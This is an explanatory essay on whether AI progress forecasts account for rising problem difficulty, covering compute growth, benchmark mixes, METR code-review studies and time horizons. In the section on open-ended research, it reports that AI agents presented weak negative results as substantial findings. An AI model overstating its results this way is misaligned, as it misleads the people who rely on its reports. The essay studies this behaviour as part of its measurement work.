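# Do AI forecasts account for how fast problems get harder?

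## What is a difficulty curve, and why does it matter to a forecast?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) fit a line to the scores that successive systems have reached on a set of test problems, or to the length of the tasks they can finish, and extend that line into the future. Critics object that the remaining problems may be far harder than the ones already solved, with the resources needed to solve them growing exponentially or faster, so that progress will fall below the line. Defenders reply that the resources going into AI have also grown exponentially, and that the lines have stayed fairly straight through years in which the problems were already getting harder. Whether the critics are right depends on how fast the resources needed grow compared with the resources available.

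### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right. Forecasters who extrapolate from past scores assume that whatever raised them will keep raising them at the same rate, on tasks no system has solved yet.

Much of the rise in scores comes from using more computation, which the field calls compute. Training compute is what a developer uses to build a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer, including for longer reasoning and repeated attempts at the same problem. More of either can raise a score, so a score means little unless the reader knows how much inference compute was used. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example. OpenAI's o3 model scored far higher than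 its predecessor o1 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, but the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. It cost about $3,000 to do a puzzle that an untrained person would do for $3.

Effective compute is computation adjusted for better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write it as A × C, where C is the training compute used and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the computation, A triples. The gains can arrive quickly. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

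The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines a 4.5-fold rise in training compute with a threefold gain from algorithms to get more than tenfold a year. Tenfold is a convenient round figure but an uncertain one, because estimates of algorithmic progress alone range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, as *The Closing Window* (2026) notes. The gain from a better algorithm may also depend on the size of the training run, a possibility that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) allows for. A method might then reduce the compute needed by a factor of three in a small run and by much more in a large one, so no single value of A would describe it.

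A difficulty curve shows how the resources needed to solve a problem vary with how hard the problem is. People use the phrase "rising difficulty" to describe at least three different facts.

### Three meanings of rising difficulty

Larger instances of the same kind of problem take more computation. A program that plays a board game by looking ahead must consider every reply to every move. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) calculate that if each player has 10 possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means considering 1,000,000. Looking two more turns ahead multiplies the work by 100, however far the program already looks. For other problems, the computation grows more slowly. Doubling the resolution of a weather model in all three dimensions takes about eight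 times the computation, because the computation grows with the cube of the resolution rather than exponentially. In cases like these, an engineer can often write down the difficulty curve before running anything.

Problems in a field also differ in how much work they take, and a few may take vastly more than the rest, a pattern called a long tail. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) fits such a tail to 96 tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, using the time that skilled professionals needed for each. In the baseline fit, each doubling of the task length that AI can handle covers about 60% of the work still left to humans, whatever the starting point. On a benchmark that sampled this tail in proportion to working hours, three doublings would therefore raise the score from 0% to 60%, then to 84%, then to 93%. Someone who saw only the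 scores would wrongly conclude from the shrinking gains that progress was slowing. The fit is uncertain, since one doubling covers anywhere from 30% to 73% across the range that Tadepalli allows for the tail, and it assumes that only a task's length determines whether AI can do it.

The third meaning is that each new advance in a field may take more research than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI research has also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, which a field can do only once. This matters to a trend forecast mainly on the supply side. If better algorithms get harder to find, A grows more slowly unless research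 effort grows to compensate.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Searching deeper in a game certainly takes exponentially more computation, but that doesn't establish how many of the unsolved questions in biology or mathematics require anything like a deeper search. A field could have a very long tail of hard problems and still yield discoveries for decades at a constant effort per discovery, if it had enough easy problems.

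### What tenfold growth buys

Suppose effective compute starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold a year, so that after t years it is 10^t. A problem of difficulty level d becomes solvable when effective compute reaches the amount the problem requires. When that happens depends on how the required amount changes with d.

| Cost of level d | Level within reach after t years | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 9 years |
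|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^d | t | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 100^d | t/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 10^(d²) | √t | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| d² | 10^(t/2) | 3.2 | 100 | about 32,000 |

With a cost of 10^d, each level costs ten times as much as the one below it. The budget also grows tenfold each year, so one more level becomes reachable each year. With 100^d, each level costs a hundred times as much as the one below it and takes two years of budget growth to reach, so progress is steady at half a level a year. With 10^(d²), progress slows down over time. The step from level 1 to level 2 multiplies the cost by 1,000, the next step by 100,000 and the one after that by ten million, so levels 1, 2 and 3 become reachable in years 1, 4 and 9, and level 10 in year 100. If the cost is only d², the highest reachable level is multiplied by √10, about 3.2, every year.

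Where every level multiplies the cost by the same factor, the arithmetic reduces to one line:

levels gained per year = log(yearly growth factor of effective compute) ÷ log(cost factor per level)

Exponential difficulty alone is therefore no reason to reject a straight trend line, because progress stays steady when the resources needed and the resources available both grow exponentially. A critic who expects the line to bend has to show either that the resources needed grow by a larger factor with each level, as in 10^(d²), or that the resources available are about to grow more slowly.

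Computer chess gives a rough check against history. Thompson and colleagues assembled records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points in Elo, the rating scale that chess players use. The programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, a factor of 10^0.14. Multiplying 242 by 0.14 gives a predicted gain of about 34 points a year, and the actual average was 37.6. Ratings rose roughly linearly over the six decades, while computing power increased a hundred-million-fold. The relation is a correlation, but the engineers who built Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, planned their hardware using a similar estimate of 200 points for each tenfold gain in speed.

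Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues the critics' case by looking at how much compute each improvement takes. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. In most fields, needing 70 times the resources for a visible improvement would be a bad sign. The essay adds that better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed about threefold a year, only lower the constant in front of the resource curve and don't change its shape. This is a fair criticism of how many resources progress takes, but it matters less for a forecast of dates, because a threefold saving every year is worth about half a level a year on the 10^d curve, exactly as much as tripling the compute every year. The essay acknowledges that progress per year can be impressive even when progress per unit of resources is not.

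An algorithm that changes the shape of the curve helps far more than one that saves a constant factor. Alpha-beta pruning lets a game program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice, and in the best case it halves the exponent, as Forethought points out. In that case, with 100 possible moves a turn, the computation needed to look d turns ahead drops from 100^d to 10^d. If computing power grows tenfold a year, the program can then look one more turn ahead each year instead of half a turn. The saving is tenfold at depth 1 and a thousandfold at depth 3, and this dependence on scale makes a single figure for algorithmic progress misleading. A forecaster who assumes that all future improvements will save only a constant factor leaves out the ones that would matter most, though nobody can predict when those will come.

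Progress can be slow even on a polynomial curve, the gentler kind. In OpenAI's 2020 results on language models, the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy means the inverse of test loss (a measure of the model's error in predicting text). Forethought calculates that halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. If compute grows tenfold a year, that increase takes about six years.

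Steady progress on an exponential curve also requires effective compute to keep multiplying at the same rate. If it grew 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold, the pace on the 10^d curve would halve. If it instead grew each year by the 9 units it gained in the first, AI would still reach level 1 in year 1, but it would not reach level 2 until year 11 or level 3 until year 111. Thompson and colleagues have a similar worry, that once chips stop getting cheaper, exponentially more computing power will cost exponentially more money, which few buyers will pay.

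Whitfill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. When they replace the past trend in compute with OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, their forecast for when AI will complete month-long tasks at a 50% success rate moves from 2029 to 2033. The size of the delay depends on their assumption that compute for experiments, rather than researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms, so that a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If AI systems could keep improving algorithms on fixed hardware, the delay would shrink or vanish.

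### How the levels get their numbers

All of these results depend on what counts as one level. If the problems on the curve 10^(d²) are renumbered by squaring their levels, the old level 2 becomes level 4 and the old level 3 becomes level 9. A problem at new level n then requires 10^n units of effort, and one level is solved every year. The slowdown disappears, even though each problem requires the same effort and is solved on the same date as before. This works for any rising curve, because difficulty grows exponentially by definition when each problem is numbered by the logarithm of the effort it requires. "Difficulty is exponential" and "progress is linear" therefore mean nothing until someone fixes the scale.

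In weather forecasting, the computation needed grows polynomially with resolution but exponentially with accuracy. If doubling a model's resolution takes eight times the computation, then a tenfold increase in computing power slightly more than doubles the resolution. In the figures that Thompson and colleagues collected from the United States weather service, each tenfold increase reduced the error of a three-day temperature forecast by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

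Benchmark percentages are especially weak scales, because how much progress a ten-point gain represents depends on which tasks the designers chose. Theoretical models have a similar problem. Tadepalli concedes that the level of technology in the model "has no natural units", so the data can determine only ratios between growth rates.

A difficulty scale therefore needs to be based on something other than the AI scores it has to explain. Instance size, such as the number of turns of look-ahead, is exact, but it can only compare problems within one family, because turns of chess can't be converted into steps of a proof. Human working time can compare problems across families, assuming that what takes people longer is also harder for machines. The compute or money needed to solve a problem shows most directly what a budget can buy, but this amount changes whenever algorithms improve, so each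 figure needs a named model and a date. Numbering difficulty levels by the logarithm of this amount makes the curve exponential by definition, so the remaining unknown is how many problems worth solving lie at each level.

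## Why can gains on easily scored tasks overstate progress on harder ones?

A benchmark's designers choose how many problems it has at each level of difficulty. If most of the problems are easy, the score climbs quickly while AI systems are learning to solve those, and a forecaster who extrapolates that trend will expect the hard problems to be solved at the same pace. Designers also prefer tasks that are easy to score with a program or an answer key, and AI developers train their models on similar tasks. Scores may therefore rise faster than the models' ability to do work that is harder to check.

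### How the mix of problems shapes the score

Suppose a benchmark has 80 problems of difficulty 0 and 20 of difficulty 6, and that a system's chance of solving a problem is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system solves half of the problems whose difficulty equals its ability. Each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of solving a problem by e, about 2.7, so in this example any system's odds are about 400 times lower on a hard problem than on an easy one. Suppose the best system's ability starts at −1 and rises by exactly one unit a year.

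| Year | Ability | Easy problems solved (of 80) | Hard problems solved (of 20) | Score | Line through years 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 0 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | 58.5 | 0.1 | 59 | 59 |
| 4 | 2 | 70.5 | 0.4 | 71 | 77 |
| 5 | 3 | 76.2 | 0.9 | 77 | 96 |
| 6 | 4 | 78.6 | 2.4 | 81 | over 100 |
| 7 | 5 | 79.5 | 5.4 | 85 | over 100 |
| 8 | 6 | 79.8 | 10.0 | 90 | over 100 |

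In year 3 the line fits almost perfectly and predicts a score of 96 for year 5. The actual score is 77, because by then the best system solves 95% of the easy problems but only about one of the 20 hard ones. Ability never grows more slowly, but the yearly gain in score shrinks from more than 18 points to less than 4 as the easy problems run out, then rises to 5 as the hard ones come within reach. The apparent slowdown in year 6 and revival in year 8 result from the designers' choice of problems.

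An S-shaped curve fitted to the first three scores and levelling off at 100 predicts 88 for year 5, which is closer than the straight-line prediction but still 11 points too high. The early scores contain almost no information about the hard problems, since the year-3 system has an 87% chance of solving none of them. If 80 of the problems were hard and 20 easy, instead of the reverse, the year-5 system would score 23 rather than 77.

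Fitting a line to an earlier part of the same curve produces the opposite error, a forecast that is too low. In the three years before the table starts, when ability is −4, −3 and −2, the scores are about 1, 4 and 10. The best-fitting line through those scores predicts 21 for year 3, but the actual score is 59. A straight line therefore tends to forecast too low before the steep part of the curve and too high after it, and a forecaster can't always tell which part the latest scores belong to.

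*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) formally models how a benchmark changes as it ages. A problem best distinguishes good systems from better ones when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems, and it distinguishes them less as their ability rises further above that difficulty. In the table, the 20 hard problems supply 7.6 of the 8.9 points gained between years 6 and 8. The benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. Leaks make matters worse because easy problems are more likely to appear word for word in training data, and a model can then recall the answer.

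Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of writing a new problem rises faster and faster with its difficulty, since few people can write problems that the best systems fail. If so, benchmarks will tend to run short of the hard problems forecasters need. This assumption about the market for experts is plausible, but the model doesn't establish it.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

One way around the mix of problems is to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method assumes that

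score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-curve as in the example above. The slope α is large when a benchmark's problems are close together in difficulty, so that a small gain in capability moves the score a lot. Nobody observes C or D directly. A computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once, which in the original fit were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

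Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a third model took both of their tests. Suppose every slope is 1. Model X scores 50% on test A, so its capability equals A's difficulty. Model Z scores 73% on A, which puts it one unit above X. Z also scores 12% on a harder test B, which puts it two units below B's difficulty. Model Y scores 50% on B, so its capability equals B's difficulty, which is two units above Z and three above X.

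The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the fit sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the fairly straight trend isn't built into the method. But the spacing between models depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

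Joint estimation would solve much of the problem in the worked example if the easy and hard problems came as two separate benchmarks, because the fit could then recover the steady gain of one unit a year. It could not recover that gain from the combined benchmark, because the index uses average scores instead of results on individual problems, and a mixture of two difficulties doesn't follow a single S-curve.

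The scale is least reliable at the hard end. On a 50-problem benchmark with a slope of 1, a model five units below the benchmark's difficulty should solve 0.3 problems on average, and a model eight units below should solve 0.02. Both will probably score zero, so the score can't distinguish a gap of five units from a gap of eight. In the actual fit, the newest and hardest benchmarks have few good scores, and *A Rosetta Stone* warns that their estimated difficulties are very uncertain and probably too high.

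A problem harder than any in the index has no estimated difficulty. Extending the trend gives a capability of about 4.4 units by October 2028, but this is only a forecast of scores on benchmarks like those already in the index. It can't be used to predict when AI will cure a disease or prove a famous conjecture unless someone first works out how many units of difficulty that involves. The trend can also change, as it did around April 2024, when the best-fitting slope nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A trend line fitted that September would have given slightly low predictions for the following year.

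### Tasks that a program can check

Combining benchmarks doesn't help with work that no benchmark covers. Esposito and Zhang point out that benchmark designers usually pick tasks with a clear question and a verifiable answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the main tests of AI systems on AI research, and a program scores most of them. MLE-Bench has 75 data-science competitions, and RE-Bench has seven engineering problems in machine learning. Automatic scoring is cheap and repeatable, but it leaves out much of what researchers do, such as choosing which hypotheses to test or recognising that an approach has failed.

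The tasks also tend to be small. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 500 issues (reported bugs or requested features) from open-source software projects. A system succeeds if its code passes automatic tests. In a sample that METR examined, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average.

Developers train models on easily scored tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to the highest-scoring attempts. When a program does the scoring, a developer can run many attempts at little cost. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that models may therefore do better on tasks a program can score than on tasks it can't.

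A single ability number isn't enough if ability grows faster on checkable tasks than on others. Suppose ability on both kinds of task is −1 in year 1, then rises by one unit a year on checkable tasks and half a unit a year on the others. In year 1 the system solves 27% of the problems of difficulty 0 in both groups. By year 5 it solves 95% of the checkable ones and 73% of the others. This gap opens even though the two groups are equally difficult at the start, so a critic can't conclude from such a gap alone that the remaining problems are harder.

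### The same code under two standards

Researchers can separate the effects of harder problems and stricter scoring by having different judges score the same work. METR has done this twice with code.

For the 2025 comparison, METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, worked on the issues without help or seeing the tests. Its code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

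METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, and one did not perform its main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time a human took to do the whole task. The estimate is rough, and the people who made it had not written the original code.

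An all-or-nothing standard can produce a score as low as zero out of 15 even when most of the work is good. Suppose acceptance depends on five independent requirements. If a system meets each one 80% of the time, it meets all five only 33% of the time. At 90% the figure is 59%, and at 95% it is 77%. A strict score can therefore stay low for years while the system gets better at meeting each requirement, and then rise quickly.

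METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with outside judges. Four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written code changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

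METR divided the models' approval rates by that 68% so that the maintainers' inconsistency would not count against the AI. The adjusted rates still averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Part of this gap comes only from stricter scoring, since some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. In other cases the code broke something else or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed a real fault. METR also tried a more lenient rule that counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met roughly that standard, but the models' scores were still only around half their automatic scores, so objections to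 minor details can't explain most of the gap.

The models had only one attempt at each issue, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable code.

OpenAI has warned that automatic tests can also be too strict, since tests written for one particular fix can reject other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review code that failed the tests on 27 issues and found this problem on only one, although the issues came from just three projects.

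Forecasters need to know whether the gap between test scores and expert approval is growing. If approval follows the scores with a constant delay, a forecast based on the scores will be early by that delay. If approval improves more slowly, the error will keep growing. METR found that approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. For models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. In one of the three projects, approval rose faster than test scores.

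Comparing points per year is also misleading on an S-curve. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year and expert approval always lags the test score by two years. In the year the test score rises from 50% to 73%, approval rises from 12% to 27%, so it seems to be improving more slowly. Two years later, approval rises from 50% to 73% while the test score rises from 88% to 95%, so approval seems to be improving faster, even though the lag hasn't changed.

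The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* is more sceptical and questions whether METR's approval rates rose at all. It also cites METR's estimate of the time horizon at a 50% success rate, which is 50 minutes when success means passing tests and 8 minutes when it means maintainers' approval. *A Rosetta Stone* infers from its capability trend that the horizon doubles about every five months. At that pace, a sixfold gap equals about 13 months of progress, provided that the horizon grows equally fast under both standards. Anyone who doubts that approval is rising would reject that assumption, and five models are too few to settle the matter.

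### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues used no automatic scoring. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model is suited to.

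An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps on its own, worked on each question using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for renting processors, and open access to the web. The researchers behind the original papers then graded the agent's papers on a six-point conference scale. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, and both graders were confident in rejecting them.

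The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Only one technical obstacle, a software bug, needed a human to fix it. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

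The agents failed on judgement. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents presented weak negative results as substantial findings. One grader called the step from a few failed tests to a general conclusion "a huge leap".

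This probably wasn't only because the graders were strict. The agents could consult an AI reviewer told to read each draft as a conference referee would, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It also raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

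This task was harder than the engineering it involved, but in a way that difficulty curves don't usually measure. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so a larger budget would not obviously have helped. A forecast based only on effective compute has no good way to account for a task like this.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Blind review would have removed those biases, but it is noisy too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody knows how much AI progress depends on such open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined metrics, failing at open-ended research matters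 less for a forecast of AI progress.

### From written code to released software

Someone still has to review good code, combine it with other work and release it before anyone can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measure how much of the gain from AI remains after these stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, to make it less likely that the comparison group was using AI privately.

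For developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, the effects were:

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by human bottlenecks. In their model each stage combines what comes from the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes for each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong this effect is:

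output = (½ × X^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code and H is the human effort to review and release it. Both start at 1. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If AI raises X to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to 1.24. If AI made code unlimited and free, output would rise only to 1.26.

This gap exists mostly because people later in the process still work at their old speed. It doesn't show that the remaining problems are harder for AI, or that anyone applied a stricter standard to its code. The gap could narrow quickly if AI took over reviewing as well, or persist for years if companies insist on human approval. Forecasts of economic effects have to include such bottlenecks, but these bottlenecks are weak evidence about what AI systems will be able to do.

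Releasing more software doesn't guarantee that people use it either. The number of new apps across four large marketplaces combined has grown since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the marketplaces. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. Their study is also observational, so the timing of adoption could affect the results. Developers may adopt a new tool just when they are about to get busy, and matching on past activity can only partly correct for that.

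### Why extrapolation can also underestimate progress

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolating from present tasks makes forecasts too cautious. Erdil accepts that trends are often the best guide to tasks AI can already do to some extent, but tasks it can't do at all have no trend to extend.

Erdil's main example is a 2016 list of important AI capabilities that left out answering questions, writing programs, generating images and doing mathematics, all of which were prominent by 2025. Nobody could have extrapolated those from the systems of 2016. He makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add only 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% of tasks that language models might affect and assumed that 23% of those would be worth the cost of automating,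 so fewer than 5% of all tasks would be automated. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for a better version of today's technology, but not for the technology that will exist in ten years.

In the worked example, Erdil's point concerns the left side of the S-curve, where a forecaster who sees scores of 1, 4 and 10 will predict far too little progress. The critics are describing what happens after the easy problems run out, and both views can be right about different tasks.

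Erdil instead estimates how difficult tasks are from the resources the human brain uses. The brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over the first 30 years of life, and the largest AI training runs already exceed that. But AI developers still lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10^45 operations, and developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. Erdil assumes they are equally likely to find such an algorithm within each remaining factor of ten. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors, for a chance of about 20%, which he halves to allow for errors in the model.

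This at least quantifies difficulty instead of ignoring it. But the resulting 10% depends almost entirely on spreading the probability evenly over such a wide range, and Erdil himself thinks the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

A second reply is that skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to other work. *A Rosetta Stone* offers some support, since it finds that models that are good at one kind of test are usually good at others. A single capability number accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Claude models are one exception, doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The larger weakness is that benchmarks overwhelmingly consist of easily scored tasks, so the correlation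 mostly shows skill carrying over from one checkable task to another.

METR's 2026 data give more direct evidence that gains on automatic tests can understate progress as well as overstate it. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. But GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 63, and its code quality was substantially worse. Two models can therefore do about equally well on the part of a job that tests can check and differ on the rest.

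Evidence from everyday work suggests that AI has been getting more useful too. In METR's randomised experiment of early 2025, experienced developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools. Reporting on a newer experiment, METR (2026) thinks AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026, but calls its data unreliable. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too small.

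Epoch AI looked at 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into the public code of Codex, its coding tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of their working days, contributors produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. People had accepted this work into a real product, so it had passed more than an automatic test. But the time estimates came from AI models, and a company that sells coding agents may not be typical.

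None of these studies directly measured how much improvement carries over by training a model only on checkable tasks and then testing it on other work. The amount that carries over may matter less if AI models become good enough judges to score the other work, because developers could then use reinforcement learning on that too. The AI reviewer in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues found many of the faults that experts found, which is encouraging. But both papers it reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

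## Does measuring tasks by human working time solve the problem?

METR's time horizon replaces a benchmark's percentage score with a length of human working time. This avoids some of the weaknesses of percentages by giving forecasters a scale that has no maximum and covers tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. But a task that takes people twice as long may be far harder for a machine, or barely harder.

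### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's suite consists mainly of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI model then attempts every task, typically six to eight times.

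METR next fits an S-curve for each model that relates its success to the length of the task. METR (2026) gives the formula as

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and σ is the same S-curve as in the benchmark examples. A computer finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

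For Claude Opus 4.5, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.77. At that slope, the model would have a 63% chance of completing a task half as long as its 50% horizon and a 37% chance of completing one twice as long.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

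METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as a measure of serial human labour, meaning work that one person has to do in sequence. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for four hours.

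### What the scale assumes about difficulty

For a given model, the odds of success in METR's formula depend only on the ratio of the model's time horizon to the time the task takes a human. Doubling a task's length from one minute to two therefore reduces the odds by the same factor as doubling it from eight hours to 16. The trend line adds a stronger assumption, that raising the horizon from one minute to two is comparable progress to raising it from eight hours to 16.

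Measuring tasks by human working time doesn't guarantee that each doubling in length is equally hard. A two-day task might be two ordinary days of work, or it might need an idea that few people would have on the first day. Each doubling could stay equally hard if long tasks are mostly more of the same work. But if they contain harder thinking, later doublings will take more progress than earlier ones, and the trend should eventually slow.

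The line has been straight so far, and this is a real finding. METR doesn't use AI results to set the lengths of its tasks, so the units don't force the horizon to grow exponentially. But the line shows progress per year, not the resources each doubling took.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's original estimate was a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again (METR, 2026). It kept the original estimates for models from before 2023.

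| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, expanded suite | Growth per year, expanded suite | Time to go from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 25 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 11 months |

The last column starts from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and ends at about a month of full-time work. A forecaster who uses all the models since 2019 would expect month-long tasks in early 2028, while one who uses only the models since 2024 would expect them in January 2027.

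The forum post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that the faster pace since 2024 is temporary. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Developers could increase that fraction quickly while it was small, but it can't exceed the whole budget.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend. On the expanded suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models on both suites and found that each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A fourfold gain on the old suite would be about a 5.3-fold gain on the new one. The estimate is rough because it uses only seven models (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), but it suggests that a doubling isn't a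 fixed unit even within METR's own work.

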